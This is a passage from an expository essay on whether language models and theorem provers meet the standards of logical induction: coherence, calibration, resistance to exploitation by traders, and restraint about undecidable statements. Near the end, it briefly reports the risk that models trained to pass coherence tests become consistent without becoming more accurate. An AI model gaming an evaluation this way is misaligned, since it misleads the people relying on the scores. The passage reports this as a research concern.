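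Correcting incoherent answers after the fact seems to help less. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model related questions and adjusted the answers until they satisfied a chosen rule. The forecaster became more coherent on that rule, but it did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate.

### Learning patterns before proofs arrive

A logical inductor has to recognize a pattern among theorems before it has proved each case. Trained models do something like this when they judge statements whose proofs they have not seen. Gemini's verdicts on new research statements were better than chance, and so were the success forecasts in VERITAS. AlphaProof solved more hard problems after extra training on variants of them, so it learned from related statements before it had a proof of the target. The extra training improved its search but did not produce a probability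 that the target was true.

None of these results shows how a model's credence changes as it sees more cases of one pattern. An example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* would make a good test. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any digit is calculated, the estimate should be 90, an average of 4.5 per digit. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 should raise the estimated total to 90.5 and leave the estimates for the other 19 digits unchanged. The true total is 78, so both estimates of the total would be wrong, but they would be reasonable until more digits were calculated.

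The same example illustrates the requirement that nobody should be able to predict how a reasoner's credences will change. Before seeing the first digit, the reasoner should expect its estimate of the total to stay at 90 on average. In hindsight, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for open conjectures did not meet this requirement, because they were so high that an informed observer could have expected them to fall.

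An ordinary language model also stops learning when its training ends, except for what it can learn within a conversation. In Smith's experiments with patterns in DNA, a model's forecasts did not improve during a run. By contrast, a logical inductor reduces the influence of traders that keep losing.

### Calibration needs feedback

Calibration on problems with known answers does not reliably carry over to other material, as Wu and colleagues found when they tested their critic on obscure facts. Logical inductors have a similar limitation, because the calibration theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues cover only statements that the axioms can prove or disprove, and the strongest theorem requires prompt feedback on earlier cases. Famous conjectures can take a century to settle, so a reasoner may have to judge thousands of others before getting that feedback.

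One kind of calibration error can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to give calibrated answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Exactly one of three labels applied to each text, so the average probability per label should have been 1/3. When asked about each label separately, Jev gave probabilities that averaged 0.380, which was too high whichever labels were correct.

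The Hadwiger–Nelson problem would allow a similar check in mathematics, since credences in its three possible answers should add up to 1 for anyone who thinks it has a definite answer. A model that gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would be too confident on average, and one could tell this without solving the problem.

### From low training loss to resistance to exploitation

There is a good argument that training brings a model close to the theoretical ideal. If a trader could profit by betting against a model's probabilities, someone could use the trader's strategy to improve those probabilities. Therefore, no trader can exploit a model that no rival can improve on.

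To make this precise, let p be the model's probability for a statement and y the outcome, 1 or 0. A trader buys w shares, where w is between −1 and 1 and a negative number means selling. The trader's average profit per statement is

g = average of w(y − p)

Now consider a rival that gives the probability p + s × w, where s is a fixed number. Compared with the model's, its Brier score changes by

change = −2sg + s² × (average of w²)

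The best choice of s is g divided by the average of w², which lowers the Brier score by g² divided by that average. Since w² is never more than 1, the improvement is at least g². If a probability falls below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearer bound lowers the score further.

For example, suppose a fifth of a model's probabilities are above 0.7, and these are too high by 0.2 on average. A trader who sells one share in each of these cases earns 4 cents per statement, averaged over all statements. A rival that subtracts 0.2 from the same probabilities has a Brier score lower by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. Conversely, if no rival in a class improves on the model's Brier score by more than 0.0001, a trader whose strategy can be turned into a rival in that class earns at most 1 cent per statement on average.

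A trader can profit from incoherent probabilities whatever the outcome, and correcting them always lowers the squared-error score. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older theorem on this point. Suppose a model gives a conjecture a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. Subtracting 0.05 from each lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.610 to 0.605 if the conjecture is true, and from 0.410 to 0.405 if it is false. A model trained to the lowest possible score should therefore give coherent answers on the statements it was scored on.

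### Where the argument falls short

Training can score a credence in a statement's truth only if the answer is known, so a model could give Goldbach's conjecture and its negation 0.9 each without affecting its score. In logical induction, by contrast, a trader could profit from those prices by selling both, even without a proof of either. A trained model can be coherent about open conjectures only if what it learned from settled ones carries over, and settled conjectures may be easier than open ones or more often false.

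The argument also limits only traders whose strategies a rival in the class can copy. Training compares a model with slightly different versions of itself, not with every polynomial-time program. A trader with access to Lean, for instance, could find proofs the model has missed. And because the model is not updated on its losses after training ends, a trader who finds a lasting error can exploit it repeatedly.

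Dragonevskiy proves by example that a model can be exploited even if it has reached the lowest possible loss on its training text. Suppose half the writers in the training text say a conjecture is true and half say it is false. The believers write 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the informal ones. A model that predicts the text perfectly gives the conjecture a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal. A trader can buy a share at 30 cents by asking informally, sell it at 70 cents by asking formally, and keep 40 cents whether or not the conjecture is true.

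Dragonevskiy accepts that the model is right to take style into account, since style is evidence about what the author believed, but argues that users choose their style freely, so it is no longer evidence about the conjecture. More data or a larger model would not remove the problem, because the loss never compares answers to the same question in different styles. Something similar may happen when a model tries to prove a false statement that it would reject if asked whether it was true, though later training to follow instructions is probably part of the cause in that case.

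Dragonevskiy also measured the effect in small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their answers were nearly coherent when every question had the same format. Bets across different formats, or on a claim and its negation, guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per dollar staked.

Later training can weaken the link further, because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the percentages the model states. Wu and colleagues designed a reward that corrects this, but only on problems with known answers.

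For many value estimates, the argument does not apply. AlphaProof's value is a number of steps, which it learned to estimate from successful proofs only, and the scores in AlphaProof Nexus compare sketches with one another. Neither can serve as the price of a share. The success forecasts in VERITAS could serve as one, but the share would pay out if the prover succeeded, not if the statement was true.

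### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy tried adding the missing comparison to the training. A trader looked for profitable bets against the model's answers, and the training penalized the model for the trader's profit. This part of the training required no known answers, so one could in principle apply it to open conjectures.

The method cut the profit from negation bets about a hundredfold. But in half the runs, the model avoided losses by giving uninformative answers. An extra term that rewarded calibration on questions with known answers fixed this without making the model less accurate. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent, but it was also almost certain of its answers to most questions, which makes coherence easy to achieve. Dragonevskiy counts this result as a failure.

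Checking whether a large set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so probably no fast method can detect every incoherence. Dragonevskiy therefore proposes checking only for bets that guarantee a loss on a limited number of statements. Two statements are enough to compare a claim with its negation or with another wording, and three are enough for many rules about conjunction and implication. For any fixed limit, a computer can check all such bets in polynomial time, but a bet on more statements may still guarantee a loss for a set of probabilities that passes.

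### Restraint about undecidable statements

The theory asks for credences strictly between 0 and 1 when the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement. This is a weak requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's limiting price for a statement that the axioms do not refute is at least

C × 2^(−k)

where k is the length in bits of the statement's shortest description and C is a positive constant. Each extra bit halves this minimum, so for a description 20 bits longer it is about a million times smaller. A credence of one in a million in an independent statement could therefore be acceptable.

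Logical inductors meet even this requirement only in the limit, so a single answer of "100%" from a language model does not violate it. A better test would be whether the model is still certain when asked again after more reasoning, if it still has no proof.

There seem to be no such tests on independent statements. Famous ones such as the continuum hypothesis would reveal little, because a model's training data says that they are independent. For less familiar statements, one could ask a model for separate probabilities that a statement is true, provable and refutable. If the model treats the axioms as true, it should not give provability a higher probability than truth. It should also give some probability to the statement being neither provable nor refutable, unless it has learned a procedure that would settle the question.

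Forecasts of a prover's success cannot replace these answers, because a weak prover's forecasts should be low both for independent statements and for provable statements that are too hard for it.

### What the theory offers in practice

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm a partial solution and never presented it as a design for a working system. They claim only that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about logical facts requires. On this view, the fact that nobody could run the algorithm is not an objection to the theory, and a language model can't be faulted just for working differently.

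The theory can still supply tests. Dragonevskiy borrows the idea of limited traders from logical induction and makes it measurable on a finite list of questions. Paleka and colleagues, like Andrews and Sarkar, start from the older betting argument and stress that their methods don't require waiting for outcomes, which is a considerable advantage for open conjectures, where the alternative is to wait for a proof. The main risk is that developers train models to pass the tests. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could then become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

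Christiano and colleagues instead aim for a heuristic estimator that would revise its estimates in response to arguments. They say these estimates "need not be calibrated" but should be coherent. This approach fits the way mathematicians discuss conjectures better than a market that learns from past theorems does, since a random model of the primes is an argument rather than a record of earlier successes.

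They also show that an estimator can respect every proof and still give inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and an estimator takes the midpoint of the proved bounds on each quantity. If the only proved bounds on AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are 0 and 1, it estimates each product as 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the products must add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0.

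No known estimator has all the desired properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* also finds that avoiding predictable errors can be computationally very hard. For one problem about products of random quantities, finding a linear estimator whose errors are uncorrelated with a few simple predictors is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. An estimator with the desired properties would also evaluate only the arguments it was given, so something else, perhaps a language model, would have to find them. ARC, the research center behind this work, is interested in such estimators partly to understand neural networks.

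Current provers largely don't need estimates that meet these standards to find proofs. Lean rejects wrong proofs whatever confidence the prover assigned them, and h1 solved nearly all its Putnam problems without a trained value estimate. Sonoda and colleagues explain provers' success by their chance of finding a proof within a budget, without changing the ordinary notion of provability.

A prover's record is less useful when the prover has used up its budget without settling the conjecture. A mathematician may then have to decide whether to build on the conjecture, look for a counterexample or fund another proof attempt. The first two decisions depend on the probability that the conjecture is true, and the third depends on the probability that another attempt would succeed. Lean cannot check either probability.
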